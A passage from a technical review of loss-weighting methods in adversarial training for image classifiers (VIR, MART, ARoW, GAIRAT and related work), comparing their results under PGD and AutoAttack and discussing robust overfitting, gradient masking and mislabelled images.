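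Unlike GAIRAT's algorithm, the published VIR algorithm does not rescale the weights to average one. With the standard loss, a confident image's loss therefore falls to 0.7% of its former size when burn-in ends, while weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero, keeps its full strength. Part of VIR's effect may come from this sudden cut in the size of the updates. A baseline that shrank all losses by one constant factor at epoch 76 would separate this effect from that of the weighting.

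No independent group seems to have published an AutoAttack re-run of either method. The VIR researchers soon turned from weighting losses to varying perturbation budgets. In their 2024 paper on those budgets, Fakorede and colleagues wrote that loss weighting had done quite poorly against strong attacks. Under AutoAttack, varying the budgets gained about two points over standard training on the same two networks where VIR with the standard loss had gained 0.29 and 0.04.

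### Weighting methods of 2025 and 2026

Atsague and colleagues, who had all worked on VIR, extended LRAT's idea of using several attacks. Their method first trains an ordinary TRADES model, then attacks it with PGD-20 and CW at budgets of 0.051 and 0.061 and records the model's average confidence in its wrong answers. The weight on the TRADES penalty is the exponential of the sum of these averages, divided by a constant c. They report significant gains under CW and AutoAttack.

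The method is described as giving harder examples larger weights, but the published formula averages over a whole batch, so every image in the batch gets the same weight. If the wrong answers have an average confidence of 0.5 in every case, that weight is e^2.5 / 6, or about 2, which raises the usual multiplier of 6 to about 12. As with VIR, a comparison with plain TRADES at 6 therefore cannot show whether a gain comes from better weights or from a stronger penalty. The new model also starts from the parameters of the trained TRADES model, so it gets more training in total, and the method runs four extra attacks on each batch.

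In adversarial distillation, a small network learns from the predictions of a larger robust one. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) weights each image in this process. Mild weighting raised clean accuracy modestly with minimal loss of robustness. Strong weighting substantially reduced robustness under both PGD and AutoAttack, so in this case PGD was enough to detect the loss.

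Two methods from 2026 report clearer gains under AutoAttack, and neither weights images by their distance to the decision boundary. *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training* (2026) assigns weights to whole classes on data in which some classes have far fewer images than others. On a version of CIFAR-10 with this imbalance, its accuracy on the rare classes under AutoAttack was 25.09%, compared with 17.75% for an earlier method for the same problem. The shortage of images in those classes is a reason to use weights that doesn't apply to ordinary CIFAR-10, where all classes are the same size.

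*Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) weights images by how much the model relies on the background instead of the object. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack was 52.99% with fixed weights, 53.73% with one weight per class, and 54.56% with one weight per image. The fixed-weight version is the control that the TRADES version of VIR lacks, and weighting each image individually improves on it by 1.6 points.

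## MART and ARoW: weighting the consistency penalty

TRADES adds to the ordinary loss on clean images a penalty on the difference between the model's predictions before and after an attack. Misclassification-aware adversarial training (MART) and anti-robust weighted regularization (ARoW) leave the classification loss unweighted and vary the size of this penalty from image to image. MART enlarges it on images that the model gets wrong without any attack, while ARoW enlarges it on images where the model gives the correct class little probability after the attack. MART does better than TRADES under PGD but, on a wide network, worse under AutoAttack. ARoW does slightly better than TRADES under AutoAttack, but its lead depends on how the models are trained.

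### The misclassified 13%

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) started from images that a model misclassifies before any attack. They trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training, and it then classified 87% of the clean training images correctly. They selected the other 13% as one set and an equal number of correctly classified images as another. Then they retrained the network several times, each time changing the treatment of one set and using PGD-10 on all other images. The table gives the effect on accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255.

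| Change | Made to misclassified images | Made to correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | large drop | slight drop |
| FGSM instead of PGD-10 | almost no change | some loss |
| KL penalty added to the loss | large gain | smaller gain |

The top row is evidence against training on misclassified images without perturbing them, as MMA does and as FAT does at τ = 0. The middle row suggests that even a crude perturbation is enough. Wang, Zou and colleagues concluded that the loss on misclassified images matters more than the strength of the attack on them.

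The misclassified and correctly classified sets also differ in difficulty. Most correctly classified images are easy, and a model can probably learn the same thing from many others like them. Correctly classified images close to the decision boundary would have been a better control, because they would show whether misclassification itself matters or only difficulty.

Inverse adversarial training, proposed in *The Enemy of My Enemy Is My Friend* (2023), takes the opposite view, that aligning the predictions on misclassified examples is unnecessary or even harmful. A consistency penalty makes the attacked prediction resemble the clean one, so if the clean prediction is wrong, the penalty trains the model to repeat the error on the attacked image. MART counters this by combining the penalty with a classification loss on the attacked image, which pulls the prediction towards the correct label.

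### The MART loss

Wang, Zou and colleagues define the risk differently for the two kinds of image. A correctly classified image counts as one error if the attack fools the model. A misclassified image can also count a second time, if the attack changes the model's prediction. Replacing these yes-or-no conditions with smooth functions gives the loss for one image x with label y and PGD version x′:

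$$-\log p_y(x')-\log\Big(1-\max_{k\ne y}p_k(x')\Big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)$$

The first two terms are the boosted cross-entropy, which is the usual cross-entropy plus a term that grows with the probability of the strongest wrong class. The last term is the TRADES penalty, multiplied by one minus the probability of the correct class on the clean image. λ was 5 in the main experiments. There is no separate loss on the clean image, but gradients flow through the weight, so training can also lower the loss by raising the correct class's probability on the clean image.

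The boosted term lets the model reduce its loss by spreading probability over several wrong classes. Suppose the model gives an attacked image a probability of 0.3 for the correct class and 0.6 for one rival. The boosted cross-entropy is 1.20 + 0.92 = 2.12. If two rivals had 0.35 each, it would be 1.20 + 0.43 = 1.63, although plain cross-entropy is 1.20 in both cases. According to the explanation of GAIRAT's weakness based on the cross-entropy gradient, this spreading turned PGD away from the nearest rival. Nobody seems to have tested whether the boosted term has this effect on MART.

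Wang, Zou and colleagues tested MART's components on ResNet-18. Removing the weight, the KL divergence or both lowered robust accuracy substantially, and so did replacing the boosted cross-entropy with the plain version. Computing the boosted loss on clean images instead of attacked ones led to severe overfitting late in training. These tests all used PGD-20, so they do not show which components help against stronger attacks.

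### MART under PGD and AutoAttack

On WRN-34-10, at the best checkpoint, MART scored 58.56% under PGD-20 and 54.58% under CW, against 56.40% and 51.98% for TRADES. Wang, Zou and colleagues gave three reasons to think that gradient masking was not responsible:

- PGD-20 lowered accuracy more than FGSM did;
- attacks using the model's own gradients worked better than perturbations made against another model;
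- SPSA, which does not use gradients, did no better than PGD.

The re-runs by Wang, Liu and colleagues on WRN-32-10 tell a different story. The figures are percentages on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Clean | PGD-100 | APGD | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 86.36 | 54.88 | 55.02 | 56.18 | 53.40 |
| MART | 84.76 | 55.61 | 55.40 | 54.72 | 51.40 |

MART leads TRADES by 0.7 points under PGD-100 but trails by 1.5 under CW and 2.0 under AutoAttack, and its clean accuracy is 1.6 points lower. It still beats standard adversarial training by 2.9 points under AutoAttack, so its weakness under CW and AutoAttack is much milder than GAIRAT's. The ranking also varies with the data and network. MART was 0.3 points ahead of TRADES under AutoAttack on ResNet-18 and 0.4 ahead on CIFAR-100, but 2.2 behind on SVHN.

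*Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (Yang, Kong and Kim, 2023) introduces ARoW and also reports MART's accuracy under each of AutoAttack's four components separately. On WRN-34-10, accuracy was 56.30% under APGD with cross-entropy, 51.87% under APGD with the DLR loss, 51.28% under FAB and 58.59% under Square. Yang and colleagues attribute the differences to gradient masking. MART would still have passed the SPSA check, because Square, the only component that uses no gradients, was also the weakest attack. A gradient-free attack can fail simply because it is weak. Changing the loss that APGD maximises was the more sensitive test.

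### The bound behind ARoW

ARoW's weight comes from an upper bound on the robust error. Let F(x) be the model's predicted class, and let z(x) be a perturbed version of x, within the budget, that changes the prediction, if one exists. As in TRADES, the robust error is the natural error plus the boundary error.

Take an image that contributes to the boundary error. The model classifies it correctly, and some perturbation changes the prediction. The prediction at z(x) is then wrong, which leaves the correct class with a probability of at most 1/2, as in the bound for FAT. Every image in the boundary error therefore meets both conditions in the last term below:

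$$R_{\mathrm{rob}}\ \le\ \Pr\big[F(X)\ne Y\big]+\Pr\big[F(X)\ne F(z(X))\ \text{and}\ p_Y(z(X))\le \tfrac12\big]$$

This bound differs from the one behind TRADES in its condition on the probability, which excludes images that the model misclassifies before the attack but that the attack happens to push into the correct class with a probability above 1/2. With two classes, this makes the bound equal to the robust error, apart from ties. With ten classes, the bound can count an image twice if the model puts it in one wrong class before the attack and another afterwards.

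To get a loss, ARoW replaces the change of prediction with λ times the KL divergence, and the condition that p is at most 1/2 with 2(1 − p), which is at least 1 whenever the condition holds. PGD supplies x′ in place of z(x):

$$L_{\mathrm{LS}}(x,y)+2\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\,\big(1-p_y(x')\big)$$

L_LS is cross-entropy on the clean image with label smoothing, which spreads part of the correct class's target probability equally over all classes. At the usual setting of 0.2 with ten classes, the target is 0.82 for the correct class and 0.02 for each of the others. Yang and colleagues use it to make the model's probabilities more accurate, because the weight depends on them.

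The bound is valid but only weakly supports this particular weight. If the attack fools the model on two images, leaving the correct class with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, the bound counts both images equally, while ARoW gives them weights of 0.7 and 0.9. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that the KL divergence is not an upper bound on the change of prediction, so the loss itself does not bound the robust error.

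### An image at 0.9 before the attack and 0.3 after

If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.3 after the attack, MART's weight is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and ARoW's is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The weights always differ by the drop in the correct class's probability, here 0.6. An attack nearly always lowers that probability, so ARoW's weight is almost never smaller than MART's.

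The table adds the three images from the VIR example. For the new image, the probability of the main rival class rises from 0.05 to 0.60, and the other eight classes split the remaining probability. The penalties use λ = 6 for TRADES, 5 for MART and 3 for ARoW, whose formula doubles λ to 6.

| Image | Correct class, clean → attacked | KL | MART weight | ARoW weight | TRADES penalty | MART penalty | ARoW penalty |
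|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, robust | 0.95 → 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Confident, fragile | 0.90 → 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 4.98 | 0.41 | 3.49 |
| Uncertain | 0.50 → 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.50 | 0.63 | 1.20 |
| Misclassified | 0.10 → 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.82 |

The two weights are nearly equal on the misclassified image and differ most on the confident but fragile one, which is the kind that makes up the boundary error. MART hardly penalises the change in prediction on this image, but it trains on the attacked version through the boosted cross-entropy, which gives a loss of 2.12. ARoW has no classification loss on attacked images and relies on the penalty.

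The published ARoW algorithm differentiates the whole objective, including the weight. Reducing 1 − p_y(x′) means raising the probability of the correct class on the attacked image, and TRADES has no term that does this directly. For the fragile image, this part of the gradient on the correct logit has size 6 × 0.83 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 1.05, compared with 0.70 in standard adversarial training. So ARoW both redistributes the TRADES penalty and adds a push towards the correct label. Of the four images in the table, the fragile one gets by far the strongest push. The misclassified image has the largest weight, but its push is only about 0.02, because the push shrinks towards zero as the correct class's probability under attack does.

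### ARoW under AutoAttack

Yang and colleagues trained every method three times and kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under PGD-10 on the test set. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent.

| Data and network | Standard | TRADES | MART | ARoW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 53.98 | 54.31 | 51.84 | 55.15 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 49.30 | 49.63 | 49.61 | 51.33 |
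| CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | 28.66 | 29.07 | 29.68 | 30.42 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 47.66 | 51.06 | 49.95 | 51.93 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 | 87.19 | 88.19 | 87.88 | 88.54 |

ARoW leads TRADES by 0.4 to 1.7 points in robust accuracy, and its clean accuracy is higher in every row, by up to 1.8 points. On the wide network, it leads TRADES by 1.6 points under PGD-20 and still leads by 0.8 under AutoAttack. It scored at least 55.17% under each of AutoAttack's four component attacks.

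On that network the penalty multiplier is at most 6, the same as in TRADES, so a stronger penalty does not explain the lead. On ResNet-18, ARoW used λ = 5, which allows a multiplier of up to 10. With λ = 3, it led TRADES by only 0.5 points under AutoAttack, but its clean accuracy was 2.2 points higher. λ determines how the benefit is split between clean accuracy and robustness.

The CIFAR models also used stochastic weight averaging, which averages the parameters from many points in training. Without it, the wide-network figures change considerably:

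| Method | AutoAttack, no averaging | AutoAttack, averaging | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51.35 | 53.98 | 2.6 |
| TRADES | 53.16 | 54.31 | 1.2 |
| ARoW | 52.95 | 55.21 | 2.3 |

Without averaging, ARoW matches TRADES under AutoAttack and keeps only a 2.1-point advantage in clean accuracy. Yang and colleagues suggest that ARoW's changing weights make the averaged models more diverse, which would help averaging. But standard training, which has no such weights, gained slightly more from averaging.

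Label smoothing is another possible source of the lead, but it also makes the lead suspect, because Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, name it as a major cause of a form of gradient masking that the usual checks miss. An attack tries to raise the strongest wrong logit and lower the correct one. If the gradient of one logit is much larger and points the other way, it can lead the attack away from an adversarial example that the attack would have found by following the smaller one. Ma and colleagues' Margin Decomposition attack pursues each goal separately before combining them. It lowered the accuracy of 6 of 17 published defences by more than 2 points beyond the best single attack.

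ARoW shows little sign of this problem. On the wide network, removing label smoothing lowered ARoW's accuracy from 58.38% to 58.34% under PGD-20 and from 55.15% to 55.01% under AutoAttack, and lowered its clean accuracy by 0.8 points. If smoothing had made adversarial examples harder for PGD to find, removing it should have narrowed the gap between accuracy under the two attacks, but the gap stayed at about 3.3 points.

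Yang and colleagues also examined which images benefited. They grouped the 10,000 test images by the probability that a standard adversarially trained model assigned to the correct class under attack, then counted how many images in each group resisted PGD-10.

| Probability under attack | TRADES | ARoW | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 317 | 357 | +40 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 945 | 1,008 | +63 |
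| 0.5 to 0.7 | 969 | 1,027 | +58 |
| Above 0.7 | 3,524 | 3,529 | +5 |

Nearly all the gain comes from the three groups below 0.7. The safest images lost nothing, even though ARoW cuts their penalty the most. The pattern is the same across classes: cats, the hardest class, gained 9.2 points of clean accuracy and 4.1 points under PGD-20. Frogs lost 4.2 points under PGD-20, so some of the improvement came from giving up accuracy on an easier class.

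ARoW is not clearly better than every other variant of TRADES. HAT, for example, adds a loss on extra examples to TRADES, aiming to keep margins from growing more than necessary. WRN-28-10 trained with 500,000 additional images reached 60.96% accuracy under AutoAttack with HAT and 60.91% with ARoW.

### ARoW with early-stopped attacks

ARoW-FAT replaces the full attack in ARoW with early-stopped PGD, which runs two steps past the first misclassification. Yang and colleagues report results on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18.

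| Method | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 82.41 | 52.68 | 49.63 |
| TRADES with early stopping | 82.96 | 52.76 | 49.83 |
| ARoW, λ = 5 | 82.53 | 55.08 | 51.33 |
| ARoW, λ = 3 | 84.65 | 54.23 | 50.11 |
| ARoW-FAT | 86.21 | 53.37 | 50.07 |

ARoW-FAT is 3.3 points more accurate on clean images than TRADES with early stopping. Its lead under AutoAttack is 0.24 points, about the size of the standard errors (0.17 and 0.28). Compared with ARoW at λ = 5, it is 3.7 points more accurate on clean images and 1.3 points less accurate under AutoAttack. ARoW at λ = 3 is as robust as ARoW-FAT but 1.6 points less accurate on clean images, so stopping the attack early seems to be a better way to raise clean accuracy than lowering λ. That comparison is tentative because Yang and colleagues do not give the λ they used for ARoW-FAT.

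Early stopping also makes ARoW's weights more even. If a full attack lowers an image's true-class probability to 0.05, the image has a weight of 0.95. If the attack stops just past the boundary, at 0.475, the weight is 0.525. A guarded image at 0.8 has a weight of 0.20 in both cases, so the ratio between the two images' weights falls from 4.8 to 2.6.

### Why weighting the penalty may avoid gradient masking

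GAIRAT multiplies the only loss that an image has, so an image with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing to training. In ARoW every image keeps its full clean loss, and a guarded image whose true class has probability 0.8 under attack also keeps a fifth of its penalty. The clean loss rewards a confident prediction on every image, which should prevent the gaps between logits from shrinking so much that PGD follows the wrong classes. This is an inference from how the losses work, as no published experiment here measures the logit gaps.

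The results of MAIL, which weights images by the gap between class probabilities, fit this account. On ResNet-18, applying its weights to the TRADES penalty raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.10% to 50.60%. Applying them to MART's boosted cross-entropy lowered it from 48.40% to 47.20%. Wang, Liu and colleagues made the weights fall equally steeply with the gap in both cases, so steepness alone cannot explain the difference.

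MART shows that weighting the consistency penalty does not by itself prevent gradient masking. In Yang and colleagues' runs on the wide network, MART's robust accuracy was 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-20, compared with drops of 2.5 for TRADES, 3.2 for ARoW and 3.5 for standard adversarial training. MART also computes its classification loss on attacked images, and the boosted term in that loss may cause the masking.

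### Separating the weight from the base loss

The best existing control compares ARoW and TRADES without label smoothing, both with the same clean loss, a multiplier of 6 and weight averaging. ARoW was 0.7 points ahead under AutoAttack and 1.0 on clean images. When both used label smoothing, the leads were 0.5 and 1.3 points. The weight therefore seems to have a small but real effect. These runs do not show whether the effect comes from the larger penalty on fragile images or from differentiating the weight. Training ARoW with the weight held constant in the gradient would distinguish the two.

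Yang and colleagues also tried the reverse of MART's weight. Their confidence-weighted method, CoW, multiplies the penalty by p_y(x), which gives the most weight to images the model classifies confidently. They justify it with a second bound, whose proof assumes that a correct prediction has a probability above 1/2. This assumption can fail with ten classes, where the top class may have a probability of only 0.3. The bound holds if its factor of 2 is replaced with the number of classes.

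| Method | Weight on the penalty | Classification loss | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MART | 1 − clean probability | boosted, on attacked images | 83.17 | 56.30 | 51.87 | 51.28 |
| CoW | clean probability | smoothed, on clean images | 88.53 | 56.15 | 54.79 | 56.67 |
| ARoW | 1 − attacked probability | smoothed, on clean images | 87.65 | 56.37 | 55.17 | 56.69 |

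CoW gives the misclassified image in the earlier table a weight of 0.10 and ARoW gives it 0.98, yet the two methods score within half a point of each other under each of these attacks. They share a classification loss, while MART uses a different one and scores far lower under the DLR and FAB attacks. This suggests that the classification loss matters more than the weight. The evidence is not conclusive, because CoW and ARoW both give the confident but fragile image a large weight, 0.9 and 0.7, while MART gives it only 0.1. Strong penalties on such images could also explain the result.

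Two more MART runs, evaluated with AutoAttack, would help decide between these explanations. One would combine ARoW's clean loss with MART's weight, and the other would combine the boosted loss with ARoW's weight. If the gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy depended on the loss rather than the weight, the boosted cross-entropy would be responsible. Both runs would need the same average penalty, since a larger average raises robustness regardless of how the penalty is distributed across images.

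They would also need the same training settings. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* notes that the TRADES code used a weight decay of 2 × 10⁻⁴ while Rice and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁴, and that the two also started their attacks differently. MART is especially sensitive to such choices. On the wide network with weight averaging, it scored 51.84% under AutoAttack at the smaller weight decay and 48.94% at the larger one. That 2.9-point difference is more than three times ARoW's lead over TRADES on the same network.

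## Whether easy or hard examples cause robust overfitting

GAIRAT is based on the idea that guarded images cause robust overfitting because they outnumber the attackable ones late in training and dominate the updates. Later experiments partly support the claim that guarded images are the cause, but contradict this explanation of how they cause it. One group traced the overfitting to images with a low loss, and another traced it to hard images. These findings are mostly compatible because the groups define easy and hard differently.

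### What GAIRAT's training statistics can show

The evidence in *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* is the timing of two changes in a run with equal weights. The number of guarded images jumped when the learning rate first dropped, and robust test accuracy then began to fall.

The timing would be the same if the guarded images were a by-product of overfitting, since a network that memorises its training images becomes hard to attack on them. To test whether the guarded images cause overfitting, an experiment has to change what they contribute to training and see whether the overfitting changes too.

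GAIRAT is such an experiment, but it reduced the late fall in accuracy only under PGD-20, not under the stronger PGD+ attack. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also report that the accuracy of their ResNet-18 models falls to around 40% under the CW attack, with or without the weights.

### Removing low-loss images, or raising their loss

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, first trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with attack budgets from 0 to 10 levels. Robust overfitting did not occur at small budgets, where most attacked training images had a low loss. It was severe at large budgets, where many images had a low loss and many others had a high one.

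They then fixed the budget at 8/255 and removed images according to their loss. The model still overfitted without the high-loss images, but not without the low-loss ones. They found the same on SVHN, on CIFAR-100 and with a wider network. They left out low-loss images from the start of training, but high-loss ones only from about epoch 100, to keep the optimisation stable.

Removal wastes data, so Yu and colleagues proposed minimum loss constrained adversarial training (MLCAT), which keeps the low-loss images but raises their loss. On CIFAR-10 it applies to images with a loss below 1.5. They tried two versions:

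- Loss scaling multiplies an image's loss ℓ by 1.5/ℓ, which brings it up to 1.5. The multiplier has to count as a constant in the gradient, because otherwise the gradient would be zero.
- Parameter perturbation shifts the network's parameters in the direction that raises the loss on low-loss images, and computes those images' loss at the shifted parameters.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in per cent.

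| Network | Method | PGD-20, best | PGD-20, last | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 52.29 | 44.43 | 47.99 | 42.08 |
| ResNet-18 | Loss scaling | 56.90 | 56.87 | 28.12 | 26.93 |
| ResNet-18 | Parameter perturbation | 58.48 | 57.65 | 50.70 | 50.32 |
| WRN-34-10 | Standard | 55.57 | 47.37 | 52.13 | 46.09 |
| WRN-34-10 | Loss scaling | 64.73 | 63.94 | 35.00 | 34.51 |
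| WRN-34-10 | Parameter perturbation | 62.50 | 61.91 | 54.65 | 54.56 |

Both versions nearly close the gap between the best and last checkpoints. Parameter perturbation also gains 2.5 to 2.7 points under AutoAttack at the best checkpoint, with no loss of clean accuracy on ResNet-18. But loss scaling drops 17 to 20 points under AutoAttack. Yu and colleagues attribute this drop to the weakness that Hitaj and colleagues exposed in GAIRAT, and say they designed loss scaling only to test the cause of overfitting.

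Loss scaling is nearly the reverse of GAIRAT. If the correct class has a probability of 0.8 under attack, the loss is 0.22 and the multiplier is 6.7. At a probability of 0.95, the multiplier is 29. If guarded images caused the overfitting by outweighing the attackable ones, amplifying them this much should have made it worse. Yu and colleagues also tried dividing the loss by the multiplier, which gives low-loss images less weight, as GAIRAT does. The overfitting remained and robustness fell.

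So low-loss images seem to matter, but probably not because they take up too much of each update. The successful changes all prevent the network from continuing to lower the loss on images it already fits well. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) measured this on a ResNet-18. Late in standard adversarial training, more than 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images had a loss below 0.5, compared with only 20% with parameter perturbation.

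Two details weaken the case that low-loss images are the specific cause. First, the loss threshold of 1.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.22 for the correct class, so an image can count as low-loss even when the attack fools the model on it. On CIFAR-100 the threshold is 4.0, a probability of under 2%, which includes almost any image on which the network does better than chance. Second, in Yu and colleagues' comparison, adversarial weight perturbation, an earlier method that perturbs the parameters to raise the loss on all images, removed the overfitting almost as well. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 49.94% at the best checkpoint and 49.69% at the last, and targeting low-loss images added only 0.6 to 0.8 points.

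### Training on the hardest images

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They rank training images by difficulty, measured as each image's loss under attack averaged over all training epochs. They report that this ranking hardly depends on the network or the length of training.

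They adversarially trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs, with perturbations of up to 8/255, on the easiest 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, a random 10,000, and the hardest 10,000, each with 1,000 images per class. Robust test accuracy declined during training on the random images but not on the easiest ones. On the hardest images, training failed and the model overfitted even more severely. Ordinary training and training on single-step attacks showed no severe overfitting on any of the three subsets.

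The network trained on the hardest images was also far more sensitive to changes in its input. Liu and colleagues estimated an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which the output can change as the input changes, and found it was 39 times higher than for the network trained on the easiest images. An upper bound can be loose, but the ordering was the same at the two smaller budgets they tried.

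During training on all 50,000 images, the loss on the easiest group of images fell fastest early on. Late in training, the loss on the harder groups fell fastest while robust test error rose.

They also prove a version of the result for a linear classifier trained on two classes of points that lie closer together or farther apart. Training on the closer, harder classes gives a higher robust test error, and the difference grows with the perturbation budget. The theorem assumes many more values per input than training examples. CIFAR-10 has 3,072 values per image and 50,000 training images, so the proof illustrates the claim but doesn't cover the experiments.

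If fitting hard images is harmful, giving them less weight should help. Liu and colleagues weighted each image by the probability of its correct class under attack, in a fast training method that reuses perturbations from earlier epochs. On a wide network, this reached 46.15% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, against 44.48% for the published version of the fast method. Replacing the labels with a running average of the model's own predictions, which makes hard images easier to fit, reached 51.17%, a gain about four times as large.

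Their weight p is larger for easier images, but cross-entropy already gives each image an influence of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. With the weight held constant in the gradient, an image's total influence is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. The table compares this influence with those under standard training and Yu and colleagues' loss scaling, before any rescaling within the batch.

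| Probability of the correct class under attack | Standard | Loss scaling | Liu and colleagues' weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.08 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.34 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.46 | 0.05 |

The scheme therefore gives the most influence to images that lie near the model's decision boundary after the attack. GAIRAT was also meant to concentrate on images near the boundary, but it gives full weight to images far on the wrong side as well.

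Liu and colleagues argue that GAIRAT's failure under adaptive attacks confirms their account, since GAIRAT emphasises hard images. This argument is weak because loss scaling emphasises easy images and fails even more badly under AutoAttack, which by the same reasoning would refute their account. Both failures look like gradient masking, which is a separate problem from robust overfitting.

### Low loss now and high loss on average

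Yu and colleagues sort images by their loss at the moment of the update, and Liu and colleagues by their average loss over the whole run. An image can have a low loss by the first measure and be hard by the second. Suppose three images have these losses in a run of 200 epochs, with the first cut in the learning rate at epoch 100:

| Image | Epochs 1–100 | Epochs 101–200 | Average | Yu and colleagues, at the end | Liu and colleagues |
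|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned early | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 | low-loss | easy |
| Learned late | 2.4 | 0.4 | 1.4 | low-loss | fairly hard |
| Never learned | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.8 | high-loss | hardest |

Both accounts implicate images that the network fits only late in training, at a low learning rate. Yu and colleagues separated images that already had a low loss before epoch 100 from those that reached one afterwards, and found that the second group caused most of the overfitting. This matches Liu and colleagues' observation that the harder groups' losses fall fastest while test error rises.

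Each group's experiments contradict the simple form of the other group's claim. The 10,000 easiest images must end training with low losses, yet the network trained on them did not overfit, so low losses are not enough to cause overfitting. Training without high-loss images from epoch 100 onward still led to overfitting, so overfitting does not require the images that remain hardest. This result is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' claim, because the hard images that a network fits late in training should be among those with a high loss at epoch 100. Images with middling losses may explain the result, but testing that would require a run that removes images by their average loss in an earlier run.

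*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) offers an explanation that does not depend on which images are easy. It argues that training gives each perturbed image the label of the clean one, although the perturbation has changed the distribution of the inputs. The labels are then partly wrong, and the network overfits when it starts to memorise them. This is compatible with late-learned images being the harmful ones, since a network usually fits noise last. It would also explain why softer labels helped so much in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

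### Mislabelled images

Mislabelled images are the clearest failure case for boundary weights. If the network has learned what cats look like, it classifies a cat labelled "dog" as a cat, which is an error under that label even without an attack. The image therefore needs zero attack steps to be misclassified, and GAIRAT gives it the maximum weight. Liu and colleagues found that some of the hardest images in CIFAR-10 and SVHN are ambiguous or mislabelled, so this can happen on the standard benchmarks.

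In the batch of 128 from the GAIRAT example, suppose 100 guarded images have a probability of 0.8 under attack, 27 attackable images have a probability of 0.05, and the last image is the mislabelled cat. The network gives "dog" a probability of 0.05 before the attack and 0.01 after it. The table shows how much the cat counts.

| Method | Loss weight | Gradient on the label's logit | Share of the batch's total influence |
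|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 0.99 | 2.1% |
| FAT, τ = 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 2.7% |
| GAIRAT | 4.65 | 0.99 | 3.8% |
| Liu and colleagues' weight | 0.016 | 0.99 | 0.06% |

Early stopping hardly protects against the wrong label. FAT with τ = 0 leaves the cat unperturbed, but the gradient is already close to its maximum there. The cat's share of the influence on training even rises slightly, because early stopping reduces the influence of the ordinary attackable images by more. However, FAT trains the network to classify only one point as a dog, instead of every image within 8 levels of the cat. It extends the attack if the network starts to classify the cat as a dog.

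GAIRAT becomes more exposed to this problem as training succeeds and the attack fools fewer images. If the cat were the only image in the batch that the attack could fool, its share would be under 4% with standard training and more than 99% with GAIRAT. VIR has a similar problem, since it gives the largest weights to images that the model gets wrong before the attack.

The six researchers who designed GAIRAT knew that the step count picks out wrong labels. They co-wrote a 2021 paper, led by Jianing Zhu, on adversarial training with noisy labels. According to the survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Zhu and colleagues proposed using the number of PGD steps to select clean examples from noisy data. An image's step count can therefore lead GAIRAT to treat the image as important and Zhu's method to treat it as possibly mislabeled.

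The count alone cannot distinguish a mislabelled cat from a correctly labelled cat that looks like a dog, and the second may be worth learning from. Liu and colleagues added training images from easiest to hardest and found that the extra images helped only if training stopped early. Hard images are therefore useful if training stops early, and a method that discards all of them loses some robustness.

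The same survey also reports that adversarial training makes networks more robust to label noise. A network that has to predict the same label throughout a neighbourhood would be harder to fit to a single wrong label, and GAIRAT's weights work against this protection.

### Do weights last in networks that fit everything?

A more general problem with weighting the loss is that its effect can fade during training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with one class weighted up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights changed the predictions early in training, but after 1,000 epochs they had no clear relation to the share of images classified as dogs. Networks trained with different weights made the same predictions on 82% of test images, compared with 78% for networks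 that differed only in their random starting point.

The cross-entropy loss suggests why. When an image's correct logit leads by a large gap m, its loss is about e^(−m). Multiplying by a weight w gives

$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\ln w)}$$

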